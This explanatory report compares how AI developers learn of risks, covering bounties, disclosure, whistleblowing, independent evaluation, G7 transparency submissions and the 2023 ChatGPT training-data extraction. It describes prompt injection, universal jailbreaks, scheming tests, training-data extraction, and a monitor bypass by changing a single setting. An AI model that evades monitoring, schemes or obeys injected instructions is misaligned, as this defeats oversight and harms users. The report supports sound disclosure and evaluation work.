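# How AI developers learn of risks: outside reports, due diligence and whistleblowing compared with independent expert evaluation

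## Ways a developer learns of risks in its AI systems

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models and offers them to others, as its own products or as components of other firms' products. Developers test their models before release, but they cannot find every problem themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys twelve systems for reporting AI problems, gives one reason, which is that people use the models in settings that nobody considered during development. Developers therefore learn much of what they know about their systems' risks from other people. A customer may complain, a researcher may report a way to defeat the safeguards, a supplier may give odd answers to a routine question, or an engineer at the company may raise a concern.

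A developer may keep a *risk task force*, a standing group that collects information about risks, ranks them and assigns the response. Much of its work is *triage*, which means deciding whether a report is valid, how severe and urgent the problem is, and who should deal with it.

A developer can also learn of risks through *independent external evaluation*, in which it gives qualified outsiders access to test or review the system according to a plan, and does not control their findings. Evaluators work through a list of possible problems whether or not anyone has complained, while a report covers what somebody happened to notice.

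### Flaws and incidents

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security and fits AI imperfectly. A security *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A recruitment model that marks down women's applications does harm even if it has no such weakness. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, therefore proposed a wider term, *flaw*, for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. That definition works only if the developer has written down the intent and scope, so they also want fuller documentation. Longpre and colleagues instead define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. In plain terms, a flaw is a property of an AI system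 that can lead to harm, and security vulnerabilities are one kind of flaw.

One wrong answer is seldom worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everybody expects it to let some junk through, so the vendor learns almost nothing from a report of one missed e-mail, but must act if a user reports a simple way to get any message past the filter.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a *near miss* is one in which it almost did. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that writes guidelines for business, counts as harm injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to any of these a *hazard*, a term that includes near misses. An incident can expose a flaw that nobody suspected, but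 a system can also have a flaw for years before any incident occurs.

### Where the information comes from

A *third-party report* is information about a risk, flaw or incident from someone outside the developer whom the developer did not engage to look for it. For example, a father might notice that a chatbot has given his daughter the wrong dose for a cough medicine and write to the company. Developers invite such reports. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asks outsiders on its website to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. The sender usually sees only what any customer sees. Finding the right address can be hard. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three e-mail addresses for different kinds of report, and that the forms they compared had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the twelve systems in the study accepted anonymous reports.

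In *coordinated disclosure*, a practice from computer security, the reporter tells the developer about a flaw privately, and the two agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. Publishing at once would warn users, but also anyone who wanted to abuse the flaw. For example, a student who discovers that a certain question makes a library's chatbot reveal other readers' names might tell the vendor and hold back her blog post for three months. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation (triage), remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. The finder, the reporter, the vendor and any coordinator may each publish an advisory, so the developer gains time but cannot block publication. Repairs are more complicated for AI systems, as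 Cattell and colleagues explain. A fix may mean retraining the model, and because users of an online service cannot see which version they are using, an outsider may be unable to reproduce the problem afterwards.

In a *bug bounty*, the developer pays outsiders for valid reports of problems within a stated scope. A hobbyist might collect a reward for showing that a hidden line of text on a web page can make an AI shopping assistant give away a customer's address. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It accepts attacks like the hobbyist's if they work at least half the time, but excludes ordinary *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Researchers who probe a system also risk a lawsuit or a closed account. A *safe harbour* removes that risk through the developer's promise not to sue or ban those who test in good faith and follow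 its rules.

Someone who sends an *incident report* is telling the developer about harm that has already happened, or nearly happened. A dental practice finds that its AI booking assistant has cancelled a week of appointments and sends the vendor the logs. The sender is often the victim, who was not looking for flaws at all. (The phrase has a second use, for notices that a developer sends to others, including those that some laws oblige it to send to the authorities.)

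*Due diligence* is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents and accounts for harms in its own operations and business relationships. The OECD considers the inclusion of business relationships the main difference from other accounts of risk management, which concentrate on a company's own operations and products. For example, a developer that buys photographs for training asks the seller where they came from and whether the people in them consented, checks a sample, and repeats these steps the following year.

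A *whistleblowing channel* is a protected way for staff or contractors to report wrongdoing or danger, either within the company or to an authority. For example, a tester who sees that a colleague marked a safety check as done when it never ran could tell a board committee over a confidential line. The channel is of little use without the protection. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, say it requires clear procedures, assurances against retaliation, and no agreements that forbid people from disparaging the company.

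A developer can also learn of risks through independent external evaluation. For example, a company about to release a model might ask biologists to test whether it would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The biologists would write the questions, grade the answers and publish the result. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, while some examine a company's safety procedures instead. Researchers told NPR that such tests often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word *audit* for a more demanding version, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information measure the developer's practices against standards and verify its claims.

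Four questions separate these terms.

| | Who starts the inquiry? | What access does that person have? | Before or after release? | Who decides what is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party report | An outsider, unasked | A customer's, as a rule | Mostly after | The reporter |
| Coordinated disclosure | An outsider, who then agrees a timetable with the developer | A customer's, plus whatever the developer shares | Mostly after | The reporter and the developer, each for itself, once the agreed time is up |
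| Bug bounty | The developer makes the offer; the hunter decides to take it up | A customer's, within a stated scope | Mostly after | The developer, through the programme's rules |
| Incident report | A victim or witness | Their own records of the event | Mostly after | The victim or witness, for their own account |
| Due diligence | The developer | Whatever suppliers and partners agree to show | Both | The developer |
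| Whistleblowing channel | An employee or contractor | An insider's | Both | The company or authority that receives the report |
| Independent external evaluation | The developer and the evaluator by agreement, or a legal duty | From a test connection to nearly an employee's | Mostly before; sometimes continuous | The evaluator, apart from redactions of secrets |

Practice differs most from these answers in independent external evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators so far have tested models before release through an API, which lets them send a model questions and receive its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that they typically get little technical information and little time. Charnock and colleagues instead favour the *embedded assessment*,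 in which evaluators work at the developer's offices with access close to that of its own risk staff. The evaluation group METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found, among other things, that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic bypass the monitor entirely. Customers never use that system, so they could hardly have reported the gap.

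Developers and evaluators disagree over who controls what evaluators publish. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both voiced support for evaluators' independence in September 2026. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but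 does not seek approval over whole reports.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI may withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, and will choose which employees Apollo's staff can speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and considers the assessors credible, but he too finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Assessors can therefore be more or less independent, and judging how independent they are requires reading their contracts.

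### Three hard cases

Bug bounties belong with outside reports, although they resemble independent evaluation in paying outside experts to test a system. OpenAI (2026), for example, runs a private bounty for biological risks. Researchers apply, and those OpenAI selects sign a non-disclosure agreement. The task in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), set in April, was to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five biosafety questions. The top reward was $25,000, which OpenAI doubled in July. The program is not an independent evaluation because OpenAI picks the target, the agreement covers every prompt and finding, and payment depends on success, which the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out for evaluators. It also rewards only full or partial breaks, so researchers earn nothing for a careful account of a month's failed attempts,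 which a developer would expect from an evaluator.

A contractor may test a model under a non-disclosure agreement. If the developer chooses and pays him, sets the scope and can stop him from publishing, his work counts as the developer's own testing, because the developer controls the findings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes many early "external" assessments as hybrids of roughly this form. The agreement alone does not decide the classification. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ordinary precautions for embedded evaluators, who see trade secrets every day. The classification depends on whether the agreement covers only the secrets or the conclusions as well. This distinction can be hard to draw. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the laboratories guard as intellectual property can overlap with what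 an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. If the contractor finds wrongdoing and reports it by a protected route, that report is whistleblowing, however his testing is classified.

An employee who leaks to the press is commonly called a whistleblower, but she has not used a whistleblowing channel, which leads to someone inside the company or to an authority. She has an insider's access, but the newspaper decides what to print. If the journalist asks the company for comment before publication, the developer receives something like a third-party report; otherwise, it learns of the danger from the published story. This distinction affects how one counts cases. A leak about a real danger shows that someone inside the company knew about it and that the warning did not get through a whistleblowing channel. Perhaps there was no channel, or the employee did not trust it, or she had tried it and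 nobody acted.

### Reports in place of experts?

Specialists think well of both kinds of source. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether various measures would reduce large-scale risks from AI. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91% agreed for incident reporting and the sharing of security information, 66 to 75% for whistleblower protections, and 62 to 87% for third-party audits before release. However, the experts had to assume that every measure was compulsory and well run, and only 7.9% of them worked in industry. "Incident reporting" also meant reports that developers send to others, not ones they receive. Uuk and colleagues did not ask whether one measure could replace another.

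When a developer sets a safety budget or describes its methods to outsiders, as in the G7 countries' questionnaire for AI companies, it has to take a view on whether it can do without outside experts if it collects reports well. In some places, the law now takes part of that decision away from it. Outside experts cost money, slow down other work and see trade secrets, while much of the information in reports is free. The answer depends on whether the reports would have brought the same risks to the developer's attention early enough for it to act.

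## Internal task forces and outside reports in the G7 questionnaire

The G7 questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The group's digital ministers adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that December, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026). The code lists eleven actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and developing technical standards. Companies follow it voluntarily, and in March 2024 the ministers committed to finding a way to monitor whether they do. The OECD then wrote the questionnaire with help from seventeen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and launched it in February 2025. A small software firm and a *frontier laboratory*, a company that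 builds the most capable models, answered the same questions, which makes the questionnaire useful for comparing how developers learn of risks.

The first version has 39 questions in seven sections, on topics ranging from finding risks to AI's benefits for society. Companies can write as much or as little as they like. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the company is from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the whole submission. It can remove a company from its list for giving false information or for acting contrary to its answers, but because staff do not verify the answers, someone outside the OECD would probably have to notice the discrepancy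 first.

By the end of 2025, 25 organisations had filed submissions. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which it simplified to attract small and medium-sized firms and updated for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The new version also distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, and by late November 2026 the OECD had published 35 new submissions.

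### What the OECD asks about sources

Questions 1(d), 1(e) and 1(f) of the first version are about incident reports, third-party reports and outside experts. In 1(d), the OECD (2025) asks whether the company uses incident reports, including those shared by other organisations, to help identify risks. The company can only tick yes or no.

In question 1(e), the OECD asks what measures the company uses to evaluate risks, whether a diverse set of people can access its channels for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, and whether it has incentive programmes for responsible disclosure, such as a bug bounty. In question 1(f), the OECD asks whether and how the company uses "external independent expertise" to find and assess risks, and whether it has ways to receive reports from third parties.

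The wording of 1(f) makes companies hard to compare. A company can write at length about its auditors, leave out whether outsiders can report flaws, and still pass the OECD's check that it answered every question. A company with a good reporting channel but no outside evaluators can likewise describe only the channel. The OECD also does not define "independent", so each company decides who counts as independent.

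None of the 39 questions mentions whistleblowing, and none asks how a company checks its suppliers, although the OECD has aligned the questionnaire with its own due diligence guidance. Companies that learn of risks from whistleblowers or supplier checks have to volunteer that information in their answers to other questions.

### How three developers answered

In April 2025, KYP.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic each submitted a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. KYP.ai is a German company that sells other businesses software for analysing productivity, which they install on their employees' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories, and both filed again in October 2026. Bogen and colleagues list 24 submissions in their annex, ranging from 9 to 60 pages. KYP.ai's has 27 pages, OpenAI's 30 and Anthropic's 10. The table gives the answers from April 2025.

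| | KYP.ai | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses incident reports, 1(d) | Yes; elsewhere it lists alerts from cloud suppliers, the OECD's incident monitor, social media and data protection authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Open reporting channels, 1(e) | No answer | A disclosure policy and a feedback form for unwanted model behaviour | Refers to its website |
| Incentives for disclosure, 1(e) | No answer | A bug bounty and grants for security research | Refers to its website |
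| Outside independent expertise, 1(f) | Privacy lawyers, data protection audits, an attestation of its security controls, "external technical validation" | "Yes", with a reference to its answer on testing, which names outside testers, government institutes, METR and Apollo Research | Refers to its website |
| Ways to receive third-party reports, 1(f) | No answer | Answered under 1(e) instead | Refers to its website |

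Of the three, KYP.ai comes closest to relying on its own staff and business contacts. The heads of its business units review operational risks twice a year, and the founders then reassess them. Employees use an exact copy of the software that customers receive, partly to catch privacy problems early. To judge the risks of AI suppliers, the company uses the *Delphi method*, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. Staff can also use a whistleblower line at any hour. KYP.ai mentions it in reply to a question about insider threats (employees who might steal from or sabotage the company), probably because the form has no better place for it.

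But KYP.ai also answers yes to the part of 1(f) about outside experts. The experts it names are mostly lawyers and auditors, who examine contracts, privacy and security controls. Their work is useful for a firm whose software can take screenshots of people's computers, but it would not reveal whether an AI model helps someone build a weapon. The "external technical validation" might involve testing the AI itself, but the company gives no details.

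OpenAI uses outside expertise differently, to test its models. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, it had more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries try to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as *red teaming*. They spoke 45 languages between them and tested successive versions of the model over several months. For a later model, o1, Apollo Research tested for scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers in pursuit of its own aims, and METR tested how well the model could work autonomously and do AI research. Not all of this is independent external evaluation, since OpenAI recruits the members of its Red Teaming Network and uses their findings in its own assessment. OpenAI says it reports the findings of outside laboratories and government institutes "where possible and relevant", so it has some choice over what to include in its own documents.

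OpenAI also takes third-party reports, and it describes the outside laboratories as "an additional layer of validation". Its submission is therefore evidence that a large developer uses both, but not that either could replace the other. KYP.ai's submission does not settle whether one could replace the other either. KYP.ai mentions no channel for third-party reports, but it may still have one, since it refers elsewhere to regular customer feedback and to compliance staff whom customers and end users can contact with queries about data collection.

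Business-to-business suppliers in particular may do more than they publish. In *Shaping trustworthy AI* (2025), a review of the first 19 submissions, the OECD observes that these firms often share risk information privately with clients. KYP.ai, for example, supplies its risk assessments and security test results on request. A bank considering the software can therefore learn more about its risks than a researcher who has only the public submission.

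Anthropic answers both parts of 1(f) by directing readers to its Transparency Hub, to one section for external evaluations and another for vulnerability and incident reports. Anthropic updates the hub, so a reader who follows the reference a year later may find different text and be unable to tell what the company was claiming in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues find that about a third of the 24 submissions rely heavily on links. They also find that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, despite having the staff to give more, because these companies prefer to send readers to documents they manage themselves.

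### What a risk task force does with a report

Few developers use the name "risk task force", but many have a group or set of committees that does the work of one. The OECD found dedicated teams, specialised committees, board oversight and incident response plans among the 20 submissions it summarised in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Bogen and colleagues found dedicated AI safety teams at large enterprise technology firms. Telephone companies and IT service firms tended to give the task to the ethics committees, security staff and lawyers who already handled other risks, and wrote less about dangers particular to advanced AI. Small developers often described their testing in detail but wrote little about who was in charge.

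KYP.ai's submission gives enough detail about its procedure to follow a problem from beginning to end. The company describes most of the steps for faults found in its own tests, but an outside report would need much the same treatment. For example, a bank might use the software's feature for removing personal details and find that its clients' names are still visible in the screenshots.

1. **Intake.** The bank contacts KYP.ai's compliance staff. Other warnings arrive as automatic alerts from the companies that provide KYP.ai's cloud servers, or through its monitoring of public sources.
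2. **Reproduction.** Somebody has to establish that the fault is real and is not due to the bank's own settings. KYP.ai does not describe this step separately, but its staff could try the same settings on their own copy of the product.
3. **Severity rating.** KYP.ai defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Names that appear in every screenshot would rate high on probability, and the harm would depend on who can see the pictures.
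4. **Decision.** For each threat the company chooses between eliminating it, reducing it, passing it to another party and accepting it.
5. **Fix and retest.** The team responsible for development, security and operations schedules the repair, and testers then check that the fault has gone.
6. **Reply.** If the fault threatens a customer's privacy or security, KYP.ai informs that customer's security team, as its contracts require, and advises on what to do.
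7. **Record.** The risk goes into a company register, which KYP.ai reassesses twice a year.

The bank gets a reply because it has a contract. A student who noticed the same fault would not have one, which is one reason developers publish disclosure policies that promise outsiders a reply.

OpenAI's procedure differs mainly in how it rates and addresses risks. It sorts risks by type, such as security or legal compliance, estimates their likelihood and impact, and compares the result with set thresholds. A risk may then be acceptable, need mitigation, or be unacceptable, in which case OpenAI must redesign the system, avoid the risk or refer the decision upwards. Separate rules apply to the most dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls "High", the company must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", the company must have them before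 developing it further.

OpenAI may change a model's instructions or add safeguards to the product around it instead of retraining the model. An old risk score may no longer hold, because later training can change a model's behaviour. Reproducing a reported problem takes more work than with ordinary software, since the same prompt can produce different answers. If a task force tries a reported prompt once and sees nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

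OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a further procedure for its most serious cases, critical safety incidents. OpenAI first detects and triages the incident, then investigates, mitigates and responds to it. The last stage is external reporting, in which OpenAI has to pass on some of the information it has received about the danger.

These descriptions leave out how much power the task force has. An engineer may rate a flaw as severe a week before a product launch, and the product's manager may disagree. Bogen and colleagues therefore suggest that submissions should cover whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure, who decides in high-risk situations, how problems reach that person, and whether the board oversees the process. Without those answers, an outsider cannot tell whether a valid report would delay the launch or only be recorded in the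 register.

### How far the answers can be trusted

Three groups have studied the submissions. The OECD analysed the first 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly the staff who had drafted the answers, for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025). They also held a meeting at the University of Tokyo with companies and officials. Bogen and colleagues read 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses and conducted interviews for a study published by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

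Each study has limitations. The OECD was examining its own questionnaire. Ema and colleagues could not interview eight participants, including Anthropic and KYP.ai. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so their survey does not represent the industry. They also disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed submissions, donate to Brookings, and that one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

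Even so, the studies agree that the main weakness is self-reporting, because outsiders can confirm little of what the companies say. Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and difficult to verify. Companies seldom separated current practices from plans, and those that described red teaming rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that readers could use to judge whether it worked. The questions contributed to this, because the OECD often asks whether a company does something, which the company can answer truthfully without explaining how.

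The companies' answers are also hard to compare. Of the 24 companies, 13 described practices across the whole company, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as users of AI systems, while the rest combined these roles or took another approach. Some of the variation comes from confusion. Several people told Ema and colleagues that they couldn't tell what some questions were for or how much detail to give. The companies also had different readers in mind, with some writing for governments or international bodies and others for business clients, the general public or their own staff.

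The participants have a reasonable case for keeping the form flexible. A rigid questionnaire designed for OpenAI would make little sense for a consultancy or a company that builds on someone else's model. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed also valued the OECD's broad definition of advanced AI, which had allowed the form to cover small language models and AI agents as these developed. Completing the form also benefited some companies whether or not outsiders read it, because staff from different departments had to agree on who was responsible for what.

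Participants objected most strongly to rankings, and some protested when Ema and colleagues showed the meeting a set of criteria and a sample ranking. The OECD reports the same objection in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, with the argument that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This is a serious worry because filing is voluntary. A company that admits to having no channel for third-party reports might score lower than one that writes vaguely about its commitment to openness, and could then stop filing. Some companies already don't take part. Meta and Mistral AI helped to shape the questionnaire but did not file in the first round.

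The studies differ on verification. Ema and colleagues would credit companies for their openness in making a submission, and think that outside audits might work better under a separate scheme. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state in the submission which parts have been independently audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. The proposals are compatible, since a company can report on an audit it commissioned for another purpose. KYP.ai already does some of this by giving the years of its data protection audits, but it does not describe the findings.

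The case for flexibility is much weaker for the two parts of 1(f). A company of any size can state whether outsiders can report a flaw to it and whether independent experts have examined its systems. The OECD could ask for the two answers separately without ranking companies. Complete answers would still show only that the arrangements exist. None of the 39 questions asks how many outside reports a company received, how many proved valid, or which dangers it first learned of from outsiders.

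## Flaw reports from outside researchers: the 2023 ChatGPT training-data flaw

On 11 July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities discovered a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training text. OpenAI had not engaged them to look for flaws, and some of them worked for a competitor. They told OpenAI privately on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). The paper documents the discovery and disclosure well but does not establish what OpenAI did about the flaw.

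### What the researchers found

Language models mostly learn patterns from the large amounts of text they are trained on, but they also *memorise* some passages and can reproduce them word for word. This matters more for a stranger's phone number than for a famous poem. OpenAI had further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to behave as a helpful assistant, and this seemed to have solved the problem. When Nasr and colleagues tried an existing technique on it, only 0.02% of the *tokens* (words or parts of words) in its output belonged to copied passages. Their new technique made the model stop responding conversationally and copy about 150 times as often.

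OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of public web text they had assembled, and counted a passage as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. With $200 worth of queries they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and the personal details of dozens of people. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. Those outputs came from the attack, so ordinary users would have seen personal details far less often.

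The count of copied passages is probably too low. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online but only 70 in their own collection. Their estimate of the total, about a gigabyte of training text, is much less certain because they extrapolated it from the behaviour of a different model.

The researchers did not understand at first what they had found, and neither did several other people who noticed the same odd behaviour in early August and discussed it publicly. An OpenAI employee who read those posts would have seen a chatbot producing nonsense. Nasr and colleagues explained the behaviour, which required a research team and a very large body of text for comparison. They worked with the same access as a customer, but few people who write to a developer have an evaluator's skills, as they did, and the time to use them.

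### What OpenAI did, and what a test might have caught

OpenAI had opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, offering between $200 and $20,000 per flaw, so it already had staff and a procedure for outside reports. In their disclosure statement, Nasr and colleagues give the dates but do not mention a reply or a repair, writing only that they believe it is "now safe to share this finding". Outsiders therefore know when OpenAI received the warning, but not how it rated the flaw or what it changed. Even if OpenAI had blocked the technique completely, the memorised text would still have been in the model.

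The outside report was an imperfect substitute for an evaluation because it came more than half a year after ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. Whether evaluators would have found the flaw sooner depends on what OpenAI had let them see, because ordinary prompts revealed far more memorisation in a sister model with less conversational training. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they knew ChatGPT had memorised, gave it the beginning of each in an ordinary prompt, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them, while the sister model completed 75%.

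An evaluator who could only send questions to the finished chatbot might well have declared it safe. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing such a model's privacy will be difficult without access to the underlying model it was built from. An evaluator with that model and the training data could have looked for memorised text directly, before release. The case therefore favours outside reports over evaluation through the chatbot alone, but not over evaluation with this deeper access.

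### When several developers have the same flaw

The researchers also shared their findings with the makers of the other models in the study, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, because they had found memorised text in every open model they examined. Larger models were more vulnerable. The technique they used on ChatGPT worked on no other commercial model they tested, but the underlying weakness was common because developers train their models by similar methods and on much of the same public text.

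A flaw can also spread because companies share a component. Suppose a travel agency and a bank both build chatbots on the same developer's model, and a researcher finds that a certain kind of message makes the travel agency's chatbot reveal confidential instructions. The agency can add a filter to its own chatbot but cannot retrain the model. If it doesn't forward the report, neither the developer nor the bank will hear of the problem. The researcher may not know whose model the agency uses.

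Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*:

- **Standard flaw reports.** A researcher could describe a flaw once, in a form that any developer's staff can sort and compare. For the 2023 flaw, the report might have given the model version, the share of outputs with copied text, and the other models on which the technique failed.
- **Disclosure programmes of broad scope, with safe harbour.** Developers would accept reports about harmful behaviour as well as security holes, and the safe harbour would cover testing for both.
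- **A way to pass a report to every developer affected.** The researcher would not have to guess who else has the flaw, find each company's address and negotiate a separate publication date with each.

The last of these is the hardest to set up. Whoever passes on the reports would hold many unrepaired flaws in one place, and a leak would expose many companies at once. Developers would also have to act on the reports they receive. In one earlier case, a team told several companies that an invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their commercial language systems, but it got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

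That case comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They note calls for the same three reforms and provide the best measurement so far of how far companies are from the second.

### What vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for a public way to report vulnerabilities to each vendor by searching bug bounty platforms, the web, and a standard file in which websites publish their security contacts. They found 168 policies and divided the text of each by subject, such as scope, rewards and legal terms.

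They then split the relevant text from the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws into 422 passages. Two researchers independently coded a random 100 of these. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82), so one researcher coded the rest. The researchers also used archived web pages to trace how the policies had changed since 2018.

| Group | Vendors | Share | What they do |
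|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Explain how to report AI flaws, though they may exclude some kinds |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accept vulnerability reports but say nothing of their own about AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Have no reporting channel (96 vendors) or refuse AI reports (7) |

The last group is less hostile than the label "restrictive" suggests. Piao and colleagues suggest that many vendors without a channel are young companies that have not yet set one up. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may also still act on reports of them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has such a policy, but it has repaired at least one AI flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's computer.

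Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic were among nine proactive vendors that gave researchers detailed guidance. OpenAI was among eight that sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel, although it has since opened its safety bounty. Safe harbour clauses, which protect researchers, appeared in 67% of the policies of vendors that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others.

Whether a vendor accepts a report depends heavily on how the vendor describes the flaw. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all 9 cases that mentioned it. *Prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, was in scope in 10 cases and out of scope in 4. Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 cases and out of scope in 8. *Hallucinations*, in which a model invents facts, were in scope in 1 case and out of scope in 6.

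To compare this with actual harm, Piao and colleagues matched 47 of the vendors to 320 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Several large vendors paid close attention to model theft and to *adversarial examples* (inputs an attacker has altered to cause mistakes), though each accounted for less than a tenth of the incidents.

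This mismatch is probably smaller than it looks, because the database relies on journalists and members of the public, who notice an offensive chatbot more readily than a stolen model. A company may also repair a security flaw quietly, in which case nobody records an incident. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that they could not see private bounties or internal testing. They recommend that vendors at least collect reports of offensive output and follow the trends, but they do not ask vendors to pay for these reports. They also recommend that firms building on somebody else's model either forward reports to its developer or tell researchers where to send them.

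The figures cover published policies, not whether companies answer reports. In February 2024 one researcher tested this by sending trial reports to companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the British or American government. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, but most companies did badly on the test, and they did worse on flaws in models than on cybersecurity. Google and Nvidia earned full marks. Publishing an e-mail address and replying to messages would have been enough to put a company in the top five.

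### Bug bounties at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The three companies' bounties have grown since then, but they still separate security from safety, and their maximum rewards are higher for security. OpenAI raised its maximum for a security flaw to $100,000 in March 2025, by which time it had rewarded 209 reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further increase in November 2026. The maximum in OpenAI's safety bounty, which is open to the public, is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The $172,000 security maximum is about 23 times as large.

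Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks for longer. It offered up to $15,000 in an invitation-only programme in 2024 and $25,000 in the one described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now raises this to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic gives accepted applicants free access to a model with its current safeguards and a set of harmful biological questions, then pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

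Google announced its AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the basic maximum reward is $20,000, and bug hunters had already earned more than $430,000 for reporting flaws in Google's AI products under an earlier scheme.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest payment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
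| OpenAI, security | Flaws in software and services | $100,000; $172,000 with bonuses | No model content without a verifiable security impact |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | No ordinary jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Selected applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement |
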